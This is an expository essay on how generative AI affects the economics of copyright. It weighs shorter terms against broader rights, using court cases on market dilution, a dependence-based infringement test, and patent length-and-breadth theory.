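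The cut would shorten the novelist's copyright from 110 years to 90, and on the earlier assumptions the lost 20 years are worth only about $6 to her on the day she publishes. Dalla Riva expects more from wider statutory licences, which he calls compulsory licences. Since 1909 American law has let anyone record a cover version of a song by filing some paperwork and paying a set royalty. Jimi Hendrix's "All Along the Watchtower", for example, is a cover of a Dylan song. Dalla Riva would extend the idea to samples and perhaps to fictional worlds such as *Star Wars*, though he accepts that this might lead to a lot of bad *Star Wars* stories.

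Much of the campaigning in 2026 has been against new rights, including two articles by lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In August, *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argued that copyright exists to promote new markets and new creators, and that using it to protect the profits of large rightsholders helps neither the public nor individual artists. In October, *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) questioned whether the lawsuits over AI training are between small authors and giant companies.

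Stephan Kinsella, who opposes all intellectual property, goes much further. In C4SIF's *When AI Will Let Us Make Our Own Movies* (2026), he looks forward to making his own films of fantasy novels that Hollywood will never adapt, and says copyright is the obstacle. His estimates of when this will be possible are worth little as forecasts because they come from chatbots, one of which predicted that a skilled hobbyist would be able to make a single high-quality film in two to five years. But he is right that the owner of a novel can forbid such a film for as long as the copyright lasts, however cheap it becomes to make.

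### Imitations, and output that nobody wants

Pollock's "copies" are unauthorised reproductions of the author's own work, so a machine-written mystery in the novelist's style does not count as one. Economists have done little work on such imitations so far. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the theory of generative AI and intellectual property as still limited, and the early models it discusses deal with training data and copyright in AI outputs.

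The novelist in the opening calculation, whose cost fell to $10,000, needed four years of copyright to cover it. If imitations also halve her income, she needs nine. If they cut it by two-thirds, she needs 23 again, because her income has fallen by the same proportion as her cost. If they cut it by 70%, even a perpetual copyright would not cover her cost. So the case for a shorter term holds for her only while her cost falls by a larger percentage than her income.

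Defenders of a shorter term can reply that an author's lost income is not always a loss to society. Suppose readers value a novelist's new mystery at $8 and a free machine-written one at $7. She can charge at most $1, which is the value her book adds. If $1 a copy does not repay her for a year of writing, society is better off when she spends the year on something else. This reply holds only if the machine's mystery would exist without her. If the imitation depends on her book, she created most of the $8 in value but collects only $1. Goldstein and Salib's poets who invent new styles are in that position.

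In *Copyright reform and the incentive to create*, the economist Eli Dourado compares a shorter term to a pay cut. He argues that creators with no better option carry on, and those who switch fields produce something else of value. Opponents of a shorter term worry about evidence that creators reduce their output after learning that their works train AI, according to a briefing for the European Parliament (2025). However, those creators were reacting to training, and they might not react the same way to losing a distant year of copyright.

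A flood of cheap works also undermines one of Pollock's conditions. He could take rising output as a good sign because his model assumes that each additional work makes society better off. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market where that assumption can fail. Each seller who deploys an AI agent makes searching slightly harder for everyone else, but ignores that effect. As the cost of AI output approaches zero, its volume grows sharply, good work becomes harder to find, and total welfare can fall even if AI creators owe no royalties. The number of new titles could therefore rise enough to meet Pollock's condition while readers are worse off. The number of works people value is a better measure, because it could fall while the total rises.

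This is not an argument for longer copyright, though. Purely machine-made works already have no copyright in the United States, yet people still produce them in large numbers. The paper recommends managing the congestion directly.

A practical difficulty is that AI does not cut every creator's costs by the same amount. A detective novelist may save two-thirds, while a biographer who spends six years in archives and interviews may save very little, yet the same copyright term applies to both. At the decay and discount rates used above, a 28-year term would cost either of them about 5% of what a perpetual copyright is worth. The four-year term that suits the novelist would cost them 65%, and the biographer might save too little to make up for the loss.

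## The case for broader copyright because imitating costs less

A longer term would do little for an author whose readers switch to imitations soon after she publishes. Suppose again that the novelist's costs fall to $10,000 and her income falls by 70%. She needs $30,000 from a successful book, but hers is worth only about $29,550 to her on the day she publishes. Making her 110-year copyright perpetual would add less than a dollar to that, while a right that stopped the imitations would add about $69,000. This difference is the case for broadening her copyright to cover more imitations rather than lengthening it.

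### Why style stayed free

When imitating a style took skill and time, copyright could leave style unprotected without much harm to authors. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Annie Liang and Jay Lu review the dispute over whether it should still do so now that AI has made imitation easier. Critics of present law say that style is often the main thing an audience pays for, so a law that protects only expression lets AI systems legally take an author's customers. Some of them, including the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun, argue that the scale and accuracy of machine imitation have weakened the original reason for leaving style unprotected. Defenders reply that the law excludes style deliberately, because nobody can say exactly where a style begins and ends, and owners of styles could stop later artists from building on them.

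Federal copyright first covered sound recordings in February 1972, under a law Congress had passed the previous October to stop pirates from duplicating records on cheap tape. The law let owners stop others from duplicating a recording but expressly allowed anyone to imitate it with other musicians. A sound-alike then required a singer, a band and studio time, whereas a music generator needs only a prompt. Congress may simply have wanted to leave performers free, but it treated copying and imitating differently at a time when copying was cheap and imitating was expensive. Now that both are cheap, advocates of broader copyright can fairly ask whether the law should keep that distinction.

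### Market dilution

One way to close the gap is to hold AI developers responsible for the competition their models create, without changing the definition of infringement. In the United States, a developer who copies books to train a model needs either permission or a fair use defence, which allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under a theory called market dilution, the fourth factor includes harm to a work's sales from many competing AI outputs, even when none of them copies the work.

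The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the theory in May 2025, in a prepublication report on AI training. The office noted that the statute refers to any effect on the market, and gave the example that thousands of machine-written romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones the model learned from. It also thought that outputs in an author's style could count as harm, but admitted that this was uncharted territory. In a 2024 report on digital replicas, the office had declined to recommend a right over style itself.

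Vince Chhabria, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, reached a similar view a month later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Courts usually compare an original with a single later work, so the similarity between the two matters. Chhabria reasoned that similarity matters much less when a model can produce endless books at almost no cost, because together those books can swamp a market even if none resembles the plaintiff's. He concluded that developers would generally need to pay for training material. He guessed that AI books would do little to Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to go on writing.

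Even so, Chhabria ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had barely raised the argument and offered no real evidence for it. He also acknowledged that no court had ever decided a case based on this kind of indirect harm.

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the same theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors over the training of Claude. He called the training "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different use. He considered the authors' fear of competition no better than a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) covers the part of the ruling that went against Anthropic, which held that building a library of pirated books was not fair use.

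Chhabria rejected the comparison, saying that teaching children is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless rival books. He has the better economic argument. A child who learns from mysteries may become one more mystery writer, but she has to spend months on each book and recover her own costs, which limits the competition she adds. Alsup has the stronger argument about what copyright has traditionally protected, since authors have never had a claim against new books that took nothing protected from theirs.

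Dilution is also hard to limit once a court accepts it. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) describes a brief in which Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favor wide access to their work, calls dilution "ordinary competition." The group warns that a rule made for AI will not stay limited to AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of Julia Quinn, author of the *Bridgerton* novels. If readers buy romances that other people wrote with AI and that copy nothing of hers, copyright gives her no way to keep those books off the market. The theory includes no threshold for too much competition and no explanation of why large numbers of cheap books by human ghostwriters would be any different.

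### What the courts have done since

Neither June 2025 ruling has produced an appeals decision on fair use. The parties in *Bartz* settled. In *Kadrey*, a trial on other issues was due, and a July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) lists no interim appeal of the fair use ruling.

The first appeals ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, in a case about AI that was not generative. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had trained a system on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes in its Westlaw database. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that copyright covered 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, concludes that the court focused on the model's purpose and gave little weight to the fact that a model was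 involved. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and expects the reasoning to apply more widely.

The Third Circuit's ruling in the Westlaw case may not extend to the novelist. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Ross used Westlaw's material to build a direct rival to Westlaw. A chatbot that can write mysteries also answers tax questions and debugs software, so a court would find it harder to conclude that its purpose is to replace her.

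The ruling that matters most for dilution will probably come from Sidney Stein, a federal trial judge in Manhattan who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including suits by *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. By Kang's count, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither side. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. The written arguments were complete by November 24, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but the court had not yet set a hearing.

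The Justice Department is on OpenAI's side. Its statement of September 1, which The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces, calls Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed" and makes two main objections:

- Courts should judge training and outputs separately. Training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace anybody's book, and courts can deal with an output that copies a book when one appears.
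- Outputs that merely share a genre with a book take nothing that copyright protects. The statement quotes the law professor Edward Lee, who calls a genre an "uncopyrightable idea or method of expression".

Brinsa's reading of the Ross case counts against the first objection, since the Third Circuit seems to have considered the product that the training served. But the Manhattan court is in a different circuit and does not have to follow the Third Circuit. The second objection is harder to answer, because Congress would have to change a basic rule of copyright to overcome it. The department also told Stein not to defer to the Copyright Office's report, so two parts of the federal government now disagree about whether dilution counts.

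In a California case, music publishers have asked the court to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). At an October hearing, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI system might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports.

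### A test based on dependence

Dilution also weakens each author's own claim. If a model learned to write mysteries from 10,000 books, removing the novelist's book from the training data would leave the number of machine-written mysteries about the same. Her loss is real, but the use of her book hardly caused it. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed for neither side, that individual rights are a poor fit for such collective harms. He allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may sometimes count, presumably where outputs replace a particular author's work without reproducing it.

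Liang and Lu propose that an AI output infringes a work if it depends on that work, meaning the system could not have made the output without the work in its training data. Under current law, the test is whether the output resembles the work.

Liang and Lu represent each work as a point in space, with a coordinate for each of its features. A corpus *C* is a set of works, and a generator *g* maps it to *g*(*C*), the set of everything the generator could produce from it. Liang and Lu assume that existing works stay producible, that adding works never shrinks the set of possible outputs, and that running the generator on its own outputs yields nothing new. An output *x* infringes a work *c* if *x* is in *g*(*C*) but not in *g*(*C* without *c*). An output is permissible if the generator could still produce it after any single work was removed from the corpus.

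The simplest generator produces every blend of existing works. Suppose the horizontal axis measures how dry the dialogue is and the vertical axis measures how short the chapters are.

1. Three books sit at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so the model can produce anything in the triangle between them. Without any one of them, only the straight line between the other two remains. No point lies on all three lines, so every output infringes at least one book.
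2. A fourth book appears at (1,1), and the model can now produce anything in the square. One output is permissible, the point at the centre, because the model can reach it by blending either pair of opposite corners. Removing one book blocks only one of those routes.
3. Each corner now gets a second, nearly identical book. Removing any one of the eight changes nothing, because its twin remains, and the whole square becomes permissible.
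4. The novelist publishes at (2, ½), with dialogue twice as dry as anybody else's. The model can now also reach a triangle stretching from the square to her book. That triangle is a third of the total area, and every output in it infringes her work.
5. Another writer publishes at (1½, ½), halfway along the triangle. The share that depends on the novelist falls from a third to a sixth.

(Steps 1 and 2 adapt an example from Liang and Lu; the others are new.) The last step shows that the rule awkwardly makes further imitations lawful once one imitation enters the training data as a work in its own right, because the model then has a second route to the same part of the space. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the corpus always enlarges the permissible set.

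Their main theorem describes what happens as works accumulate, which depends on how often somebody produces a work far from everything before it. If the distribution of works has light tails, like the bell curve, extreme works become rare so quickly that a new record barely beats the old one. If works are also spread out in every direction, the permissible share of what the model can produce tends to 100% as the corpus grows. As with the twin books, removing the most extreme work from a large corpus barely shrinks what the model can reach, because other works lie nearly as far out. The theorem covers any generator that can blend its outputs smoothly and does not change sharply when the corpus changes slightly.

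With heavy tails, breakthroughs far beyond all earlier works keep arriving, and dependence can persist. Liang and Lu illustrate this with a Pareto distribution, which often describes bestseller sales. A one-dimensional calculation, which they did not publish, shows how this differs from light tails. With an exponential distribution, which only just counts as light-tailed, the most extreme work accounts for about 12% of the model's range when there are 1,000 works and about 7% when there are a million. With a Pareto distribution whose tail exponent is 2, it accounts for about a third in both cases.

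Liang and Lu conclude that single works in mature genres, possibly including genre fiction, will soon lose their claims, while avant-garde art and literary fiction may keep theirs. This would hurt the detective novelist, because many other books have features like her short chapters and retired judge, and a model trained without her work could probably produce something close to it.

The theorem shows where dependence is heading but not how fast it gets there, and the speed may matter more. Real works differ in far more than two features, and in a space with many dimensions almost all the volume lies near the edge. If removing a book shrinks the model's reach by 1% in every direction, the permissible share is still about 98% in two dimensions, but with 300 dimensions it could be as low as 5%. A court could then find that most outputs infringe someone's copyright, even in a crowded genre.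 The result depends on how the court measures differences between works, which the model does not specify.

Testing for dependence is hard too. The direct method is to retrain the model without the book and see whether it can still produce the output, but retraining a large model costs far too much. Liang and Lu suggest cheaper approximations, such as using methods from research on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of particular training data, or comparing models that different companies trained on different data. If a model that was not trained on the novelist's book produces similar mysteries, the book was not essential. Sag's brief cites Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who reported in August 2026 that researchers often cannot attribute the outputs of diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, to particular training works.

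Authors could claim more by suing together. A model might still produce an output if any one of the novelist's books were removed from its training data, but not if all of them were. A claim over her whole catalogue, or over the books of several authors, can therefore cover outputs that a claim over one book would not. Liang and Lu conjecture that small groups would still lose their claims as the corpus grows. Whether very large groups would also lose theirs is an open question.

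### Who else a broader right would stop

A right against imitation could also stop human artists, who learn by imitating. The Justice Department's statement uses the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. The comparison is unfair to Chhabria, because his argument rests on the scale of machine output and Didion published at a human pace. It is a much stronger objection to a right over style or to the dependence test. Liang and Lu say their definition could also apply to human creation, and under it a writer who could not have written her sentences without Hemingway would infringe.

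Congress could limit the right to AI outputs, but people now write many works with AI. If a writer drafts with a chatbot and rewrites heavily, a court would have to decide whether the result counts as human work or an AI output. The rule might also push writers to hide their use of AI.

Critics such as Noble and McSherry add that a broader right would entrench the biggest owners. The Justice Department similarly argues that licence fees would go mostly to established publishers, because they own the most text, and that only the largest technology companies could afford to pay them, so both sides of the market would become more concentrated. The department is arguing for the AI industry, but its point about publishers follows if fees depend on the number of words or works.

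If Chhabria is right about Agatha Christie, unknown writers lose most from dilution, because famous ones have readers who look for their names. A right over style would do little for unknown writers, since a court could hardly protect a style that nobody recognises yet. Counting dilution against AI developers would help these writers more in principle, but only if the money reached them and was not divided according to the size of each owner's catalogue.

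Noble and McSherry also point to earlier panics. John Philip Sousa predicted in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would ruin composition, portrait painters feared the camera, and film studios fought the video recorder. Composition and portraiture survived, and photography led to photojournalism. But in 1909 Congress extended copyright to mechanical reproductions of music, in the same law that set the royalty for cover versions. Composition survived the gramophone under a broader copyright, so the episode does not show that the law could safely have stayed as it was.

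### How long a broader right would need to last

Someone who accepts the case for a broader right could still want either a shorter or a longer term. The novelist's example supports a shorter one, because if a broader right stopped her imitators, she would need a term of only four years to break even.

Pollock's formula can also give a longer best term if copyright is broadened to block imitations. When imitations make an author's income fall by 20% a year while readers' interest fades by 5%, the best term is between 8 and 9 years. A right that stopped the imitations would return both rates to 5% and the best term to about 15 years, because a late year of copyright would again be worth something to her. But it would also take cheap substitutes away from readers, which raises the deadweight loss. If that loss doubled, with everything else the same, the best term would be three years in the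 2007 version of the formula and nine in the 2008 version. The best term therefore depends on how much readers value the imitations that the law would block, which nobody has measured.

Broadening copyright without changing its term would be the most restrictive choice. Under the present term, the novelist's heirs could object to dry dialogue and short chapters until the end of 2136. The dependence test is milder, because each claim weakens as other authors publish similar works. In a crowded genre, a claim might run out within a few years regardless of the statutory term, so the length of the term would matter mainly for the rare work that no other work closely resembles.

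## The case for a short but broad right

Economists who study patents have weighed length against breadth for decades. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, and lawmakers can make it more valuable by adding years or by widening the range of rival products it blocks. A right that blocks close imitations but lasts only a few years seems to suit creators whose costs have fallen and whose imitators' costs have fallen further. But most of the theory supporting such a right concerns inventions and predates generative AI, so the case for it depends heavily on how well that theory applies to novels and pictures.

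### Why extra years can attract imitators

The standard argument for short, broad rights comes from the economist Nancy Gallini. A rival who wants to sell a patented product can wait for the patent to expire, or can spend money now to "invent around" it by developing a substitute that the patent does not cover. A longer patent makes inventing around it more attractive. In *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation* (1992), Gallini concludes that lengthening a patent may therefore give an inventor no more reason to invent. The best patent in her model is broad enough that nobody imitates, and lasts just long enough to give the inventor the intended reward.

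Suppose a studio makes a puzzle game that earns $60,000 a year while it has no close rival. Another company could build a clone that avoids everything the law protects. The two games would then compete on price, and each would earn $20,000 a year. When the term ends, anyone may copy the game and nobody earns anything from it. The rival therefore compares the cost of the clone with the present value of $20,000 a year for the rest of the term. At 6% interest, a term of *T* years makes that value

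$20,000 × (1 − *e*^(−0.06*T*)) / 0.06

If the clone costs more than this, the rival waits.

| Cost of the clone | Longest term that keeps the rival out |
|---|---|
| $334,000 or more | Any length |
| $200,000 | About 15 years |
| $100,000 | About 6 years |
| $20,000 | About 1 year |
| $2,000 | About 5 weeks |

When a clone costs $200,000 to make, a 15-year term is worth about $593,000 to the studio. A 16-year term is worth only about $206,000, nearly two-thirds less, because the rival enters at once.

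The studio recovers a $300,000 development cost in about 6 years if it has the market to itself, but needs about 38 years if it shares the market from the start. In the 38-year case, the rival also spends $200,000 on a second version of a game that players already have, which Gallini counts as waste.

Suppose AI cuts the studio's creation cost to $100,000, which the studio can recover in under 2 years without a rival. If the clone's cost falls by the same proportion, to about $67,000, the rival stays out for any term up to nearly 4 years, so a short, narrow right still works. A broader right becomes necessary only when the cost of imitation falls faster than the cost of creation. In this example, the studio earns three times what the rival would, so it can earn at most three times the clone's cost before entry becomes profitable for a rival. With a $20,000 clone, that limit is $60,000, less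 than the $100,000 the studio spent.

With clones costing $2,000 each to make, new ones would keep appearing until each barely earned back that amount. If players saw no difference between the games, the studio would earn about as little as each clone did. A longer copyright term would protect almost nothing, and only a law that blocked the clones would restore the studio's income.

Very cheap imitation also changes why the right should be short. In Gallini's model, a short patent discourages imitation because rivals prefer to wait for it to expire. When a clone costs $2,000, cutting the term from 95 years to 14 would discourage nobody, because rivals would imitate under any term longer than five weeks. The remaining reasons for a short term are that the studio needs only a few years to recover its costs and that each year of a broad right takes more away from players than a year of a narrow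 one.

### The case for long, narrow rights

In *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, published two years before Gallini's paper, Gilbert and Shapiro (1990) gave conditions under which the best patent lasts forever and is only broad enough to repay the inventor. They treated breadth as the price the patent lets its owner charge, as Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) explain in *Intellectual Property*, a survey of this literature. Their result holds because raising the price increases the deadweight loss faster than it increases the owner's profit.

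For example, suppose 1,000 people a year would read an e-book if it were free, and each $1 increase in the price deters 100 of them. At $5, the author sells 500 copies a year and earns $2,500, and the deadweight loss, the value lost to readers who don't buy, is $1,250. At $1, she sells 900 copies and earns $900, and the loss is only $50. The loss per dollar she earns is nine times as high at $5. At 6% interest, 30 years at $1 are worth about as much to her as six years at $5, so the longer right gives her about the same reward with about a ninth of the deadweight loss.

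A long, narrow right works only if she can still charge a high enough price. If free imitations force her price down to 10 cents, she earns $99 a year, and even an endless copyright is worth only about $1,650 to her, compared with about $12,600 for the six years at $5. Once imitations push the price below about 80 cents, a narrow right of any length is worth less to her than those six years. The case for a long, narrow right therefore weakens as imitations become cheaper and closer to the original.

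In *How Broad Should the Scope of Patent Protection Be?* (1990), the economist Paul Klemperer treats breadth as the distance between a patented product and the nearest product that rivals may sell. Under a narrow patent, some customers settle for a cheaper variety that they like less. A broad patent prevents that but lets the owner charge more, so other customers give up on that type of product altogether. Klemperer shows that the best patent can be either endless and very narrow or very short and very broad, depending on which of these two losses is larger.

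Suppose 100 readers value the novelist's new mystery at $6 and a free machine-written one at $5.50. She charges $5, so they take the free one, and each misses 50 cents of value, or $50 in all. If the law blocks the imitation and she keeps her price at $5, they buy her book and the loss disappears. If she uses her stronger position to charge $7, they read neither, and the loss is $600. So a broad right does much less harm where readers have other good books to turn to, because those books keep her price down, than where it covers so much of the genre that they don't. Rufus Pollock (2006), in notes comparing these models, observes that each describes a different part of the region of possible products that an owner can keep others out of.

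### What licensing does to the argument

Gallini assumes that the inventor does nothing while imitators enter. Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer objected in 1998 that the inventor could sell them licences instead. In the game example, the rival would pay up to $200,000 to avoid building a clone, and both companies would be better off. Licensing can also lower prices, because the owner has to keep the market unattractive to rivals without a licence. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that a case can be made for narrow, long patents where licensing works, and that the analysis favors broad, short ones where it fails.

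A rival will not pay more for a licence than a lawful imitation costs, so cheap imitation makes licensing much less useful to a creator with a narrow right. If a clone costs $200,000, the studio can charge up to that much for a licence, but if a machine-written mystery costs a few cents, the novelist can charge almost nothing. She would need a broad right to have anything worth licensing. She could then deal with the few companies that run the models instead of with every imitator, though a licence covering thousands of authors might be hard to negotiate. Gallini and Scotchmer note that licensing tends to fail when each user needs many licences, as in biomedical research.

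But cheap imitation also weakens Gallini's argument. Part of the harm in her model is the money that imitators waste, and an AI that writes a mystery for a few cents wastes very little. Denicolò (1996) extended these models to races between many firms and concluded that a short, broad patent is more likely to be best when competition between products is less efficient. AI imitators spend little and charge little, which by that measure favors a long, narrow right, unless they make good books harder to find. So very cheap imitation supports a short, broad right only where creators would otherwise stop creating.

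Other models add reasons to prefer breadth. In *Patent Length and the Timing of Innovative Activity*, Gans and King (2007) let inventors decide when to innovate. They find that a broader patent of limited length can then be better than an endless narrow one, because breadth does more than length to encourage good timing. In *Sequential Innovation and Optimal Patent Design*, Riis and Shi (2012) study inventions that build on one another. They find that, for a reward of a given size, patents on inventions of greater value to society should be shorter and broader.

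Theorists have not reached agreement since then. *Patent Length and Breadth as Policy Instruments* (Meller, 2022) reviewed ten years of models and found that some favor finite patents and others endless ones, and that they disagree similarly about breadth. None of the recent models set out the conditions under which each answer would hold.

### Evidence from American drug patents

*Optimal Patent Policy for Pharmaceutical Industry* (Izhak, Saxell and Takalo, 2020), a study from a Finnish government research institute, tested Gallini's prediction that longer patents attract more imitators. Under a 1984 American law, a maker of generic drugs can apply to sell its version before a patent expires by certifying that the patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe. The study covers 3,517 patents on new drugs, about 17% of which generic makers had successfully challenged. The patents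 protected an approved drug for about 12.6 years on average.

Comparing long patents with short ones could mislead, since a patent on a valuable drug may both last longer and attract more challenges. Izhak and colleagues therefore used a change in the law. In June 1995 the United States replaced a term of 17 years from the grant of a patent with one of 20 years from the application. Patents that took more than three years to grant lost part of their protection, while faster ones lost none. After the change, the slow patents' effective terms fell by about 17% relative to the fast ones, and the rate of successful early entry fell by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points. A later reform restored some of the lost time to patents filed from May 2000. The slow patents' terms then rose by 10% and early entry by about 7 points. Overall, an added year of protection increased early generic entry by about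 five points.

To measure breadth, the study used differences in how wide a claim patent examiners allow. For patents that were 10% broader, judged by the number of alternatives listed in their main claim, the rate of successful challenges was about two percentage points lower. Izhak and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the patent office does not assign examiners fully at random.

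An extra year of patent protection lets the original drug maker keep its monopoly for longer if nobody challenges it successfully, but it also makes a successful challenge more likely. Izhak and colleagues estimate that the net effect on the incentive to develop drugs is positive, though close to zero in one of their two calculations. They recommend shorter patents, with more breadth to make up for the lost years. Their recommendation doesn't account for later inventions that build on a drug, and it depends on assumptions about challengers' costs. In their model, as in a 1999 paper by the economist Donald Wright, the shape of an imitator's costs matters as well as their size. A longer, narrower patent could still be best if extra breadth made challenges more expensive without discouraging many of them, though Izhak and colleagues think such a case is hard to construct.

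This is good evidence that imitators respond to the length of protection when imitation is expensive, but much weaker evidence about imitation that costs a few cents. A generic maker that has to pay for a legal challenge may decide that 11 years is worth waiting out and 13 is not, but someone with a chatbot has no reason to wait in either case.

### Do the results carry over to copyright?

Copyright stops only copying, while a patent also blocks a second inventor who never saw the first one's work. Even a broad copyright therefore leaves imitators free to create from scratch, which costs them roughly what it cost the original author. This makes it less dangerous than an equally broad patent. It is also weaker, because in court the author would have to show that the imitator drew on her book.

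AI models complicate the distinction between independent creation and copying. Someone who asks a chatbot for a mystery may never have heard of the novelist, but the developer may have trained the model on her books. Almost every output counts as independent if the test is what the user knew, but outputs in her manner may count as copying if the test is what the model was trained on, as they could under Liang and Lu's dependence test. A developer that could prove it had trained without her books would have the strongest claim to independence, so a broad right would give developers a reason to keep good records of their training data.

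In Gallini's model, an imitation gives customers little that they didn't already have. That may fit drugs better than novels, because readers who finish one mystery may want another. Blocking the second mystery therefore destroys more value than blocking a duplicate invention would. This is a reason not to extend the right to a whole genre, but the right could still block near-duplicates of one book.

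Gallini and Scotchmer describe copyright as narrow and easy to get, and patents as much harder to get. No examiner defines what each copyright covers, so a right that was both broad and automatic would make copy-mining more profitable. A broader right therefore needs a higher standard for protection, a registration system, or both.

### Short rights that already exist

European Union lawmakers have already adopted several short rights outside ordinary copyright. The EU's design rules, codified in February (European Union, 2026), protect the look of products, including packaging, surface patterns, typefaces and on-screen interfaces. Press publishers have a separate right (IPPT, *Article 15*), and a 1996 EU directive created one for databases.

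| Right | Term | What the owner can block |
|---|---|---|
| Press publications | 2 years, counted from the January after publication | Online services reusing articles, but not links or very short extracts |
| Unregistered designs | 3 years from first release | Copies that give the same overall impression |
| Registered designs | 5 years at a time, up to 25 | Any product that gives the same overall impression |
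| Databases | 15 years | Taking a substantial part of the contents |

The press right is short but not broad. It shows that a legislature can add a short right to an existing copyright, since it leaves authors' rights intact. It also does not cover anything first published before June 2019. A short, broad right for books should likewise cover only new ones, since existing books need no further incentive.

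The database right shows how renewal can extend a short term indefinitely. A substantial new investment in a database starts another 15 years of protection, so a database that its maker keeps up to date may never lose it. A novelist could do the same if publishing a revised edition restarted her protection.

The EU's unregistered design right is the closest existing example of a short, broad right. It arises automatically, lasts three years, and covers not only exact copies but any design that gives an informed user the same overall impression. Its owner can stop only copying, and a later designer is not liable if he "may be reasonably thought not to be familiar" with the earlier design. An artist who releases a printed fabric in the EU is therefore already protected against AI-made lookalikes for those three years, if she can show copying. The EU created this right mainly for industries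 that produce many designs with a short life on the market.

A registered design gives its owner a stronger right, which applies even against someone who created the same design independently. Designers have 12 months after release to see whether a product sells before they have to apply. A similar grace period would suit authors, who rarely know which book will succeed.

### What a short, broad right for creative works might contain

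Recent proposals have tended to adopt only half of this idea. Dalla Riva's would shorten copyright, and Liang and Lu's test would broaden it. Goldstein and Salib's copyright for provably novel works comes somewhat closer, but it governs which works qualify and does not shorten the term in exchange for broader protection. The design below combines parts of the existing rights with the patent models.

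The number of years depends on how much imitation would cost the author and how much she has to recover. Suppose the novelist keeps her ordinary copyright and, for its first few years, also has a right to stop imitations. Once that right ends, she loses 70% of her remaining income to imitations. As before, her book earns $10,000 in its first year, each later year's income is the previous year's divided by 1.05 (a fall of just under 5%), and the discount rate is 6%.

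| Length of the broad right | Value of her income on publication |
|---|---|
| None | $29,550 |
| 3 years | $48,500 |
| 7 years | $65,900 |
| 14 years | $83,100 |
| 28 years | $95,100 |

Seven years give her slightly more than half of what an endless broad right would add. If AI has cut her cost to $10,000 and one book in three succeeds, she needs $30,000 from each success, which she would earn in a single year. The biographer who saves nothing with AI and has to recover $90,000 would need about 20 years. Gallini and Scotchmer recommend that each kind of right cover works with similar needs for protection, which suggests different terms for different kinds of work. News might need days or weeks, games a few years, and long research-based books more. Lawmakers would then have to decide which category each work belonged to, and every industry would argue for the category with the longest term.

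The scope would have to be clear enough for other writers to know what they may do. Characters are the easiest part, because courts already protect some of them and an author can name them. The right could cover any new story about the retired judge, whoever wrote it. Style is much harder to cover, for the same reasons copyright excludes it. A cautious version would cover only products made largely with AI that give readers the same overall impression as a particular book, and would leave short chapters and dry dialogue free to everyone. It would not protect the author against a machine-written mystery with a new sleuth and a different plot.

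Training is easier to control, because few companies train large models. A rule could require them to get permission to train on any book published in the last few years. But this rule alone would not stop imitation, because a model not trained on a new mystery could still write a similar one from older mysteries or from a reader's description of the book.

Registration would help define the right and limit the number of claims. The author could file a short statement naming her characters and describing whatever else she claims, and pay a small fee. European practice suggests that the office doesn't need to examine each claim in depth, which keeps costs low but leaves the courts to deal with weak claims. A company that generated 100,000 characters would have to pay 100,000 fees and, in the United States, show that a human had created them.

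When the right expired, anyone could write new stories about the judge, imitate the books closely with AI and train models on them, but ordinary copyright would still bar exact copies. The freedom to build on a work matters most when its owner refuses to license it. James Watt would not license his steam-engine patents for improvements, and many delayed inventions followed when the patents expired in 1800. The best reason to limit a broad right to seven years is that it could then hold back later creators for no longer than that.

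### Letting owners pay for more time

Lawmakers could sell extra years of protection instead of guessing how many each work needs. Patent offices already charge renewal fees that rise as a patent ages, and Gallini and Scotchmer explain that these fees sort inventions by value, since only owners of valuable ones pay to keep them. After seven years, another seven years of protection against imitation would be worth about $25,800 to the novelist, and about $258 to the author of a book that sells a hundredth as many copies. With a $1,000 fee, the novelist would renew and the other author would not. Anyone could then imitate the less popular book, and no official would have to judge its worth.

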